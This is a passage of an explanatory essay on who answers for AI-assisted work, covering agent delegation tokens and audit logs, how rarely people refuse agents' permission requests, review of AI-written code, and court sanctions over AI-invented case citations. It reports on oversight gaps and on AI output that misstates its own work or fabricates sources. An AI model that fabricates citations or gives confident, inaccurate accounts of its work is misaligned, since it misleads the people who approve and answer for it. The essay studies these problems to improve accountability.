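An agent may exist for years, though each token it uses lasts only minutes, and someone has to decide what the agent may do and when to retire it. Commercial identity systems record who that person is. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, for example, distinguishes an agent's owner, who manages its technical side, from its sponsor, who is accountable for its purpose and continued use.

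The sponsor is often someone other than the user directing the agent. The memo agent's sponsor might be the head of IT, who has never heard of the packaging contract. The company would call the sponsor if the agent started deleting files, but would need the token or the log to find out whose work the agent was doing at 10:02.

Otsuka and colleagues find that products for managing agents help companies discover which agents they have and apply policies to them. But these products assume that each agent already has a trustworthy identity, which agents lack if their company runs everything on one shared key.

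### Where the record breaks

Even a company that issues delegation tokens can lose the record of who delegated to whom. The easiest way to build a sub-agent is to let it use its parent's token, but the log then shows only the parent agent. Kasselman and colleagues warn against tools that forward tokens in a similar way, mainly because forwarding makes tokens easier to steal.

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles a single handover well, but that no deployed standard lets anyone verify a chain of several. RFC 8693 can record a chain in nested `act` fields, but this doesn't prove that the chain is correct. No handover should widen the permissions, either. The file store cannot confirm this from the sub-agent's token, because the inner `act` field identifies the memo agent without showing what it was allowed to do.

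Shared registrations cause a different problem. McGuinness notes that one `client_id` may cover many agents. If the company had registered all its office agents as "office assistant", the log could show that an office assistant had read the summary for the manager, but not whether it was the memo agent, its sub-agent or the agent that sorts her e-mail.

Other systems give each agent an identity but log only the last caller. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that passes a task to a second agent, which uses an outside tool to fetch sensitive data. The log contains the second agent's request but not the first agent's part in it. An investigator who sees only this log may conclude that the second agent acted unprompted.

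None of these problems explains why the terms analyst's summary looked like his own work. The summary tool never contacted the file store, so it had no token to present. The analyst saved the file himself, as the log correctly shows, so better tokens would not have changed the entry.

### Measuring the gaps

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a record connects actions to those responsible. *Attribution completeness* is the share of actions for which the record contains the full chain of responsibility. *Attribution chain depth* is the average length of the chain that an investigator can recover.

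Both are easy to calculate for the four AI contributions to the packaging decision. Each handover, from a person to a tool or from one tool to another, counts as one link. We assume that the systems holding the spreadsheet and the memo log the person and the agent, while the file store logs only the last caller.

| AI contribution | Actual chain | Who appears in the log | Links recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
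| Spreadsheet | Quotes analyst → quotes agent | Both | 1 of 1 |
| Summary | Terms analyst → summary tool | Terms analyst | 0 of 1 |
| Extract | Manager → memo agent → sub-agent | Sub-agent | 0 of 2 |
| Memo | Manager → memo agent | Both | 1 of 1 |

Two of the four chains are complete, so attribution completeness is 2/4, or 50%. The average recovered depth is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4, or 0.5 links, while the actual average is (1 + 1 + 2 + 1)/4, or 1.25 links.

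If the file store started logging the whole token, including the nested `act` field, that one change would restore the extract's two links and raise completeness to 75% and depth to 1. But the chain for the summary, where the penalty clause disappeared, would still be missing. Both measures are averages that give the summary no more weight than the spreadsheet, even though the summary caused the problem.

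Depth is hard to interpret without knowing how long the chains really are. A depth of 1 could come from complete records of short chains or from poor records of long ones. Nian and colleagues use depth only as a diagnostic, but they include completeness in their test of whether a system is auditable.

The chains in the table show who set each tool to work, but even with perfect scores they would not show how the mistake passed from the summary to the extract and then to the memo. Nian and colleagues observe that records of an agent's run usually show what each step did but not what it relied on. An investigator could see that the sub-agent opened the summary and that the memo agent later wrote a memo, but would have to infer that the memo depended on the summary.

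Logging more events would not necessarily help. Suppose the company required staff to label AI-written summaries. If the file store has no field for the label and nothing else records it, nobody can tell from the log whether the analyst followed the rule. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable from the record, and they show that one missing field can make a rule undecidable however much else the system logs.

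The record also has to be trustworthy. Nian and colleagues rank logs on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, someone can change an entry without leaving a trace. At level 1, no one can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, a cryptographic fingerprint links each entry to the others, so altering one breaks the links after it. Level 3 adds digital signatures, which let an outsider check the log without relying on the company's own system. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is a poor reason for a company to keep its audit log in an ordinary editable database.

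### Accept liability or stop

A good log helps after something has gone wrong. Shi and DiFranzo looked for evidence of earlier intervention in 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring records, but only 6 clearly described where a person or a rule could stop the agent. These counts don't show how common such controls are, because companies may have controls that they do not publish.

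Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose stopping points they call "liability firebreaks". When an agent reaches one, it must either assume liability for whatever its sub-agents do or stop and ask a human for fresh authority. This is meant to keep responsibility from weakening with each handover. The firebreaks would be stricter for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database or sending an e-mail to an outsider, than for drafting the e-mail.

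Software cannot hold liability, so an agent that "assumes liability" gives a victim no one to sue. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem and proposes a cryptographic link between an agent's actions and a human who answers for them. The scheme would put a time limit on the authorisation and tie collateral to the agent's actions in advance.

The DeepMind proposal makes more sense if a company accepts liability for the agent. A supplier could promise by contract to cover losses caused by its agent and any sub-agents, and the agent's acceptance of a task would show that the promise applies. This could be useful when a task passes from one firm's agent to another's, because the first firm could refuse to continue until someone able to pay for mistakes had agreed to do so. It would achieve nothing in the packaging case if the company ran both agents,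 because the company would be promising to compensate itself.

Requiring the agent to stop and ask for fresh authority avoids the objection, since a human gives the answer. But the manager would surely have said yes if asked whether a sub-agent could read the contracts folder. Reading a file is also about as harmless as an action can be, so a sensible designer would probably not have required the agent to stop for approval there.

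Kasselman and colleagues do not accept a click in the agent's own window as sufficient authorisation. They would want her answer to go through the authorisation server, perhaps via a notification on her phone. This would give the company better evidence that she agreed, but it would not improve the question she was asked.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that agents should recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous, and then challenge it or ask a human to check. This suggestion fits the case more closely. A sub-agent that found both a one-page summary and a forty-page contract in the folder could have asked which one the manager wanted it to use.

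### Authorised is not the same as known

Suppose every system had worked as designed. The token named the manager and both agents, and the file store recorded all of it in a log that nobody could alter. The company could then prove that she had authorised software that read the summary at 10:02, but not that she knew the software had read it or would have wanted it to rely on a summary instead of the contract.

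The manager had asked for a memo recommending approval, and this request was translated into a token granting permission to read a folder. Kasselman and colleagues call the original request the agent's "mission", and their framework does not cover how a mission is translated into permissions. Otsuka and colleagues list verifying intent among the gaps that no current technology closes. According to Shi and DiFranzo, South and colleagues' approach at least avoids treating a user's broad intent as permission for every later act.

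An accurate log could even make the manager look worse. The permission to read the folder covered the full contract as well as the summary. Anyone who wanted to blame her could correctly show that she had given her software access to the penalty clause before she signed, even though she did not know the clause existed.

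## How much of the AI's work can an approver see?

The manager signed the packaging contract after reading a two-page memo. The company's access records may show some of the AI's work behind the memo, but few people check a log before they approve a document, so they mostly know only what the document includes about that work.

### How forty pages became two

The summary tool removed the most, reducing forty pages to one. A summary is useful because it leaves things out, but this one did not indicate what was missing. If it didn't mention a penalty clause, a reader could not tell whether the contract had none or the tool had omitted it.

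The terms analyst then saved the page under his own name, so the tool's text appeared to be a colleague's work. Real documents often mix human and AI writing. If he had rewritten two sentences and added a remark about delivery times, an ordinary file would not have shown which sentences were his and which were the tool's.

The memo then left out the most important step, which was that the sub-agent had relied on the summary instead of the contract. It presented the correct prices and the incomplete terms in the same confident tone.

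The memo was also the manager's only account of how the work had gone, and AI had written that too. Programmers who review code have the same difficulty, because coding agents often describe their own changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) cites research on descriptions that did not match the code. Projects accepted those changes less often and took longer over them, so reviewers presumably notice some of the mismatches. Reviewers can check a description against the code, and the manager could have checked the memo against the contract, but she would have had to do the reading that the memo was supposed to save her.

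Good writing makes unchecked work harder to notice. A Microsoft employee surveyed for *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) complained about polished drafts whose "confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics".

### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole wrote about approvers in this position in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and depends on who has the information.

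"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations", by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, models a boss and a subordinate who can each make an effort to find out which of several projects is worth doing. If the boss finds out, she chooses the project she likes best. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends one and she accepts it. His interests are close enough to hers that this is safer than choosing blindly among projects that include some disasters. In that case he has the real authority, although she keeps the formal authority.

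So a boss who approves nearly everything may be acting rationally. She may even gain from it, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to look for good projects. Aghion and Tirole also identify conditions that give subordinates more real authority, including urgent decisions and an overloaded boss, both of which apply to a manager with thirty contracts to clear in a week.

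The packaging case doesn't quite fit the model, which assumes that whoever makes the recommendation knows something. The terms analyst had not read the penalty clause either. The manager had the formal authority to accept or refuse the penalty, but nobody at the company had real authority over it, because nobody knew about it. The boss also has less reason to accept a recommendation here, since a summary tool gains nothing when the company makes money.

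### One error in forty

Small error rates add up quickly. Suppose a decision rests on *n* AI contributions, each with a probability *e* of containing an error. People check a share *s* of them, and a check catches an existing error with probability *c*.

An error in a checked contribution survives with probability 1 − *c*, and an error in an unchecked one always survives. On average, then, an error survives with probability 1 − *sc*, and any one contribution delivers an uncaught error with probability *e*(1 − *sc*). The chance that at least one error reaches the approver is

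1 − (1 − *e*(1 − *sc*))^*n*

With 40 contributions, an error rate of 2% and a catch rate of 80%, the results are:

| Share of contributions checked | Chance that at least one error gets through |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| A quarter | 48% |
| Half | 38% |
| All | 15% |

With an error rate of 2% and no checking, more than half of such decisions would contain a mistake. Checking a quarter of the contributions would lower that share only a little. Even if people checked every contribution, about one decision in seven would still contain a mistake.

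The formula assumes that every contribution has the same error rate, that people choose what to check at random, that they stay equally alert throughout, and that they correct every error they find. A sensible checker can do better than random by reading the contract before the delivery schedule. The formula also counts a misspelt address and a missing penalty clause as one error each.

Most importantly, the calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that an error in one contribution makes an error in another no more or less likely. This is plainly false of the packaging decision, where the extract and the memo carried over the summary's omission. If either all forty contributions were wrong or none were, the chance of an error with no checking would be 2% instead of 55%.

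Linked errors are rarer by this measure, but they can be much harder to catch. A reviewer who checked the memo against the summary would have found that they agreed, and nobody caught the missing clause until someone opened the contract.

### How often people click "approve"

A catch rate of 80% looks very optimistic for at least one common kind of approval. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The company had earlier put the figure at 93%, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber.

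The approval rate alone proves little, because most of the commands were probably safe. But Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more requests.

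Anthropic had an interest in a low human score, because it published these figures to argue for replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and a developer protecting her own project might be more careful. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the stakes were the same throughout.

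If the reviewer catches 13.6% of errors instead of 80%, checking all forty contributions reduces the chance of an uncaught error only from 55% to 50%. This isn't a forecast, because reviewing a summary is a different task from approving a command, but it does show that having a human check everything may reduce the risk very little.

People respond differently when they are asked to approve something more substantial. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests. A user may reject a plan only because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors. It does suggest that they read the plans and form opinions about them.

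Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which are text instructions to a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In August the company made the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans, and in October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. This change may well be safer. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But it also means the person responsible for the result sees fewer of the agent's steps.

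### Who reviews AI-written code?

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a *pull request*, which lets others examine it before merging it into the project. Reviewers can see every changed line and can often tell that an agent wrote it, so they are in a better position than the manager was with her memo.

Duma and colleagues studied 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found no recorded review for 61.4%. Of the pull requests with a recorded review, 58.8% were reviewed only by AI tools, 10.1% only by humans, and the remainder by both.

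In a comparison within the same projects, 28.9% of AI agents' pull requests had no review, against 34.5% of people's. The study's counts imply that a human took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's, so people do not appear to review AI code much less often than human code.

The bigger difference was in the human reviewers' comments. About 26% of their comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a command to fix a fault, compared with under 2% of their comments on people's work. Someone who tells an agent to fix a failed test is steering the work but may not have read it. A developer can also read an agent's code on her own screen before submitting it, so a missing review doesn't prove that nobody looked.

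*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025, more than half of the merged code changes written by AI agents had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, the usual level for human-written changes.

In their data, though, the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as an author checking her own work. A directing user who approves her own agent's work has some advantage in answering for the decision, because she at least knows that an agent did the work and what she asked for. The manager had that advantage with the memo but not with the summary.

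Reviewers may also look less closely with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they put 22% less effort into commenting on particular lines. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the same period. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found approval rising for agents' code, but no clear trend for human-written code.

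One innocent explanation for the trend is that experienced users learn what an agent does well and give it those jobs. The size of the changes does not explain the trend, but size is a crude measure of difficulty. Agarwal and colleagues interpret their results as showing the opposite of habituation. Both could be true if more changes now get a human reviewer but each reviewer gradually pays less attention.

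When people do review AI-written code, it seems to take them longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which humans went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

### Checking that moves down the line

Other office work leaves fewer records, so the evidence comes mainly from asking people. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees and included an open question about good and bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work they receive. Of the roughly 990 people whose answers were analysed, 63.6% said the sender should read and verify the work before passing it on.

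In the same answers, 187 people (18.9%) described senders who saved themselves effort by leaving the recipient to check facts, cut needless length or redo the work. One complained that colleagues caused "more work understanding what they're sending than they spent creating it". Another had written a document, and a co-worker used AI to summarise it, then asked the author whether the summary was correct.

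The 18.9% is the share of people who raised this theme in their own words. It doesn't measure how often the problem occurs. Some people who had experienced the problem may have written about something else, and some who raised it may have been describing bad practice in general. All the participants worked for one large technology company.

A recipient who knows that nobody has checked a document can decide whether to check it. The manager could not make that decision, because an unread summary looks the same as a carefully verified one. About 15% of respondents described looking for clues that a sender had not read the AI's text, such as stock phrases or leftover formatting. This method misses senders who tidy up the prose without checking the facts.

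### Why people keep quiet about AI

Contributors could tell the approver what AI did, but they have reasons not to. Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and his colleagues tested one of these reasons in six studies published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026. *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes the game they used in the first four.

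Workers in a pilot study wrote a social media post and reported how many minutes it had taken. Supervisors, recruited separately, never saw the post and learned only whether detection software had classified it as the worker's own, AI-generated or plagiarised. They chose whether to rely on the worker's reported time or pay to verify it. A supervisor who relied on an honest report earned $1.50, one who verified earned $1.00, and one who relied on an exaggerated report earned nothing.

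The first study asked whether 392 full-time managers would rely on a report about working time. The predicted probability that they would was 68% when the worker had written the post, 24% when AI had written it, and 11% when the worker had plagiarised it. Because the report was about working time, these figures do not show that managers think AI-assisted work is less accurate.

They probably also overstate how far trust fell. With these payments, a supervisor who only wants to maximize her average bonus should rely on the report if she thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to be honest. A small extra doubt could push many supervisors below that threshold. Some extra doubt was reasonable, since a worker whose post was produced by AI in a few seconds has more room to exaggerate. Still, Dolan reports that trust also fell on standard questionnaires, and that the gap remained after the researchers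 accounted for how competent and professional the supervisors thought the worker was.

The penalty applied even among supervisors who used AI themselves. It lost statistical significance only when the organisation had a policy that explicitly encouraged AI use. Staff at a company that merely tolerates AI therefore probably still have a reason to hide their use of it.

Researchers at the University of Arizona also ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and trust fell each time someone disclosed using AI, whether to grade students' work or to write a job application. The software company Atlassian ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 American office workers. Participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a hypothetical colleague for a prominent project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical.

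Yet about three-quarters of the workers Atlassian surveyed said they were open about their AI use with managers and colleagues. They may be exaggerating, or they may mean that they are open about using AI in general, which doesn't help an approver much. The terms analyst could tell everyone that he uses AI all the time, and the manager would still not know that it had written this page.

People often leave their AI use unmentioned without meaning to hide it. Choudhuri and colleagues found that 5% of respondents rejected or reversed the idea of special disclosure, some because they considered AI too ordinary to mention and others because they thought it unprofessional *not* to use it. One respondent said that employees, including themselves, put their work through AI because the company tells them to. Earlier research cited in the paper found that some workers don't tell clients about AI because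 they assume the clients can recognise it.

Approvers may trust AI more than the people who send them work do. In a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, a third of the managers and executives trusted it over their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of other employees (Batchelder, 2026, *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*). Managers may therefore mark a subordinate down for using AI and then trust the output of their own AI tool.

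### Managers never saw everything anyway

Managers approved work they had only partly seen long before AI. They didn't watch their analysts read contracts, and organisations ran for a long time on memos that left almost everything out. This is a good argument against requiring an approver to see every step. In some ways AI is easier to inspect than people are, because a company can log an agent's steps and rerun its task, whereas an employee may misremember what he read in March.

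But managers had other ways to judge human work. In the Microsoft survey, respondents could often learn about a colleague's reasoning and doubts by talking to them, and they judged people by how they took criticism and corrected their mistakes. With AI, they wanted to see the sources and uncertainties in the output. If the manager had asked the terms analyst whether anything in the contract worried him, he would probably have admitted that he had read only a summary. Her memo agent would most likely have answered the same question with a reassurance generated from that summary.

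A manager could also rely on what she has learned over the years about which analyst is thorough and which one rushes. That knowledge is less useful once both send her text from the same AI tool, particularly if she doesn't know they are using it.

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed framework for teams that work with AI, points out that a tool can generate a twenty-page report in seconds, but checking it takes hours, often for the skilled people whose time the tool was supposed to save. Bara also argues that AI output gets less scrutiny because it looks polished. He offers no field data for this, though the complaints from Microsoft's staff are consistent with it.

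A clear one-page summary of a forty-page contract used to be decent evidence that its author had read the contract, because it was hard to write one otherwise. Now it may show only that someone uploaded the file to an AI. The manager assumed that the author of the page in the folder had read the contract, and nothing on the page indicated otherwise.

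## How do courts treat people who signed work without knowing AI was used?

Courts have seldom excused lawyers for not knowing that AI was used in a brief they signed, though they have often reduced the penalty for that reason. At least one lawyer must sign each brief, and a judge who finds something wrong with it can order everyone involved to explain under oath who wrote what. Judges have often had reason to do this since 2023, because language models sometimes make up court cases, with plausible names, page numbers and quotations. The judges' orders are probably the clearest record of people who approved AI's work without knowing it was AI's. Lawyers who file a bad brief often have to explain themselves in public, which managers who sign a bad contract rarely have to do.

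### What a lawyer's signature promises

In American federal courts, the signature duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who presents a document to the court certifies that, to the best of her knowledge, its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. That knowledge must be "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The Supreme Court held in *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991) that a signature also certifies that the signer has read the document. The test is objective, so an honest belief that the citations are good does not help a signer if a reasonable lawyer would have looked them up. The signer also can't pass the duty to a colleague.

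The rule does not depend on who wrote the document. In *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C*, Linda Kevins (2026), a New York judge applying similar state rules, dealt with a lawyer who had copied another lawyer's brief, including its fake cases. The lawyer denied using AI. Kevins did not believe the denial, but held that citing the cases was sanctionable whether or not the lawyer had used AI. She also quoted a 2018 bar association opinion on plagiarism, which says a lawyer's signature on a brief is "a commitment to take responsibility" for what it argues, not a claim to have written it. Lawyers have always signed work that juniors wrote, and on this view signing work that AI wrote is little different.

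Supervisors have a separate duty under rule 5.1 of the professional conduct rules, which most states have adapted from an American Bar Association model. In *Hill v. Workday, Inc* (2026), Magistrate Judge Peter Kang of the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out California's version. Managers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that their firm has measures to keep its lawyers within the rules. Anyone who directly supervises another lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyer complies. A supervisor is also responsible for the other lawyer's violation if she knew of it in time to prevent or limit the damage and did nothing.

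Only the last of these duties depends on what the supervisor knew. A partner who did not know that her associate used AI cannot have ignored a known problem, but she may still have violated her own duty to supervise.

### Lacey v. State Farm

The case most like the packaging contract is *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in the federal court in Los Angeles. State Farm withheld documents it considered legally privileged. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master, an outsider who handles part of a case for the judge. Wilner asked both sides for short briefs on the privilege question. The law firms Ellis George and K&L Gates represented the plaintiff.

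Trent Copeland of Ellis George, the most senior lawyer on the team, was busy preparing for a trial when he used the legal research tools CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, along with Google Gemini, to prepare an outline with case citations. On 9 April 2025 he e-mailed it to a partner and an associate at K&L Gates without mentioning AI. The associate, who drafted the brief, had once worked at Copeland's firm and believed someone there had already checked the citations. The associate verified the cases he found himself but not the ones in the outline. The partner read a draft, made general comments and presumed a proper check would follow. Copeland assumed whoever drafted the brief would check it. His firm filed the brief on 14 April without anyone having checked the outline's citations.

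K&L Gates already had a strict policy that blocked its lawyers from using any AI tool until they had been trained on it, and nobody who worked on this brief had access to one. The policy did not stop AI-generated research from arriving by e-mail from a trusted colleague at another firm.

Wilner found the brief persuasive and went to read the cases it cited. One did not seem to exist, and another was real but did not contain a long quotation attributed to it. He e-mailed the lawyers that afternoon. About two hours later they filed a new version without those two errors, and the associate explained that the references had been "inadvertently included". The new brief still contained about half a dozen AI errors. Wilner learned that AI was involved only after he ordered sworn statements. About nine of the original brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and two of the cases did not exist.

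K&L Gates argued that it deserved no sanction because its lawyers had not used AI, did not know that Copeland had, and had good reason to trust him. They had not signed or filed the brief either; Copeland, the one person who knew, had signed it. Wilner accepted that the K&L Gates lawyers had not known, and he criticised Copeland for sending them AI material without saying so, which "put those professionals in harm's way". But he found their conduct "deeply troubling" too. They had not checked the research, and after he warned them about part of it, they removed that part and sent back the rest. He thought resubmitting it was perhaps the worst failure of all. He concluded that the two firms' conduct, taken together, was reckless and "tantamount to bad faith".

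Wilner threw out the briefs and refused to order State Farm to hand over the disputed documents. He also ordered the firms to pay $26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 towards State Farm's legal costs, a total of $31,100. The firms were jointly liable, so State Farm could collect the full amount from either. He did not sanction any individual lawyer, according to ABA Journal's *Sanctions imposed for 'collective debacle' involving AI hallucinations and 2 firms*.

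Wilner spared the individual lawyers because he thought their admissions were "full, fair, and sincere", accepted their apologies, and saw no justice in "piling on". Copeland had told him that public exposure was enough to stop these lawyers from doing it again. Wilner agreed, but he also had to deter other lawyers, and he expected losing a motion this way to do that. He also called the affair a "collective debacle", which fits the facts because each lawyer's mistake was largely to assume that another had done the checking. That would have made it hard to divide the blame fairly.

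The client, however, lost her chance to get the documents. Wilner wrote that she was "clearly not at fault". She didn't have to pay any of the money.

### Individual signers and supervisors

Judges in three later cases did sanction individuals. In *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security*, decided in Arizona in August 2025, the only lawyer who had signed the brief accepted responsibility but pointed out that she had hired a contract lawyer to write it and assigned a junior lawyer to supervise the work. According to Technology Law's *Another Week, Another AI Hallucination Sanction*, the court gave this explanation little weight, because a signer cannot delegate the duty to be satisfied that a brief has legal support. The lawyer also said she had reviewed the brief before signing it, but the judge reasoned that if she had, she would have removed the fictitious cases.

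The court struck the brief and removed her from the case. It also ordered her to write to every judge the brief had credited with a fake case, and to give a copy of the 24-page order to every judge in her other cases. In January 2026 the court withdrew part of the order on other grounds.

A patent case in Kansas, *Lexos Media v. Overstock*, allows a closer comparison because five lawyers signed the same filings and each had done something different. Sandeep Seth had asked ChatGPT for helpful cases and put them into a brief without checking them, at a time when his mother and aunt were in hospital. None of the others knew. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026) describes what Judge Julie Robinson decided on 2 February 2026:

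| Lawyer | Knew about ChatGPT | Part in the filings | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seth | Yes | Inserted the false citations | $5,000 |
| Two senior lawyers at a second firm | No | Signed without reading | $3,000 each |
| Local lawyer in Kansas | No | Read them but did not check the citations | $1,000 |
| Junior colleague at the second firm | No | Drafted other parts and made limited edits | None |

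Seth also lost his permission to appear in that court and had to report himself to the disciplinary authorities. The second firm banned AI in drafting briefs, but, as at K&L Gates, the ban did not cover a lawyer outside the firm.

Thyagarajan, writing for the legal news site Bar and Bench, reports that Robinson found all five in violation of Rule 11, including the one who paid nothing, so not knowing about the AI did not protect anyone from the finding. Among the four who did not know, the fine depended on what they had done to check. The Kansas lawyer, who at least read the briefs, paid a third as much as each senior lawyer, even though he had caught a citation error in an earlier brief in the same case, which gave him some reason to be suspicious.

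Robinson thought the junior lawyer could have found the errors through a reasonable inquiry. But his superiors had told him to make limited edits to Seth's brief and not to review its substance, which put him in an "untenable position". He had signed work he had little power to question, and she took this into account when she set the penalty.

In *Hill v. Workday*, the court sanctioned a supervisor, Lenden Webb, who had not signed the filing. Webb runs a small California firm, and his name appeared under a letter to the court that his associate wrote and signed in July 2025. The letter cited one case that did not exist and misdescribed another. In an earlier order, *Hill v. Workday* (2025), Judge Kang sanctioned the associate, finding that the associate had clearly failed to check the fake citation, though its source was unclear. Webb had not researched, drafted or read the letter, so he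 assumed that the judge's demand for an explanation was not meant for him, and he did not attend the hearing.

Kang couldn't use Rule 11, because it doesn't cover disputes about the exchange of evidence. He relied instead on the court's local rules, which incorporate California's conduct rules, and on its inherent power to discipline lawyers. In April 2026 he fined Webb $1,001, which Webb, not his firm, had to pay, and ordered him to take four hours of classes, half of them on supervision. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) calls the case apparently rare, because Kang punished Webb mainly for failing to oversee someone else.

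Webb told the court that a sales representative had assured him there was "no way" the firm's AI tool could invent a case, although he had also read the supplier's disclaimer about accuracy. Since the incident, he had arranged training and bought citation-checking software. Kang gave him credit for this but was concerned that Webb had not described any procedure for checking briefs himself before they went out under his name.

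Courts have treated other supervisors more harshly. The US District Court for the Northern District of California compares Webb with a senior partner in *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case from 2025. That partner's firm was large and well regarded, and it had AI policies and training, but he did not check his team's motions. The judge thought a fine would be too light, so she publicly reprimanded the lawyers, removed them from the case, and made them send her order to their clients, their opponents and the judges in all their other cases. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, an Oklahoma judge counted the lack of an AI policy against three supervising lawyers.

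### When ignorance helped

Ignorance can still be a defence where the judge has to find bad faith. In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer, asked to end his court supervision early. He used Google Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, to find three cases and sent them to his lawyer, who thought they came from a second lawyer and filed them unchecked. None of the cases existed. When the second lawyer formally joined the case, she told the court she could not verify them.

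Judge Jesse Furman imposed no sanctions. Because he had raised the problem himself, without a motion from the other side, he held that he could impose sanctions only for bad faith. A lawyer who carelessly but honestly believed the citations were real had not acted in bad faith.

The *Lacey* lawyers cited this decision in their own defence. Wilner distinguished it because K&L Gates had a chance to withdraw its citations after the errors came to light and did not, while Cohen's lawyer said he would have withdrawn his at once if given the chance. A signer who has been told that one citation is false can no longer plausibly say that she had no reason to doubt the rest.

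Courts often treat a lawyer's response to a mistake as seriously as the mistake itself. A review by the legal data company Vaquill (2026) quotes a federal appeals court that fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted the fake cases from their brief but left in the legal claims those cases were meant to support, and the judge called this a cover-up. But NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) cites another Oregon case, *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, to show that a firm that is frank with the court may avoid sanctions.

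Except in cases that depend on bad faith, a signer gains little by proving that she did not know AI was used. Her duty was to check the content, and a proper check would have exposed the false citations whatever their source. A California appeals court stated this duty most strictly in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), warning that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified".

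### Lawyers who missed the other side's fakes

The *Noland* court imposed a $10,000 fine on the lawyer who had filed fabricated citations. It also refused to award legal fees to the winning side, partly because that side's lawyers had not noticed the fabrications or told the court about them. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes several similar decisions. A Minneapolis judge found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not looked up the cases his opponent cited, but did not sanction him because he had not cited any fake cases himself.

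Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, objects that it is "somewhat of a slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own submissions are accurate. April Dawson, a law professor who tracks these decisions, replies that lawyers owe it to their clients to answer the other side's arguments, which means reading the cases those arguments cite. A lawyer who tries to read them will discover which ones do not exist.

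Dawson's reply shows that a lawyer who signed work without knowing AI was used did a poor job for her client, but not that she misled the court. So far, judges have mostly treated the two differently. They have usually criticized the lawyer or denied something she asked for. Losing a fee award can still cost more than a typical fine, so the difference may be small in practice.

One of the harsher decisions supports the objection less than it first appears to. In a California dispute over a pet dog, one former partner's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The other partner's lawyer didn't notice they were fake and drafted a proposed court order that relied on them, which the trial court adopted without checking it. Her client appealed because of the fake cases. In March 2026, the appeals court agreed that the trial court had been wrong to rely on them, but held that he had lost the right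 to complain because his lawyer had by then repeated the false citations in a document of her own.

Lawyers whose own parts of a joint brief were accurate, like the junior lawyer in Kansas, could make a similar objection after signing it. The answer to them is simpler, because a signature covers the whole document.

### How many cases there are

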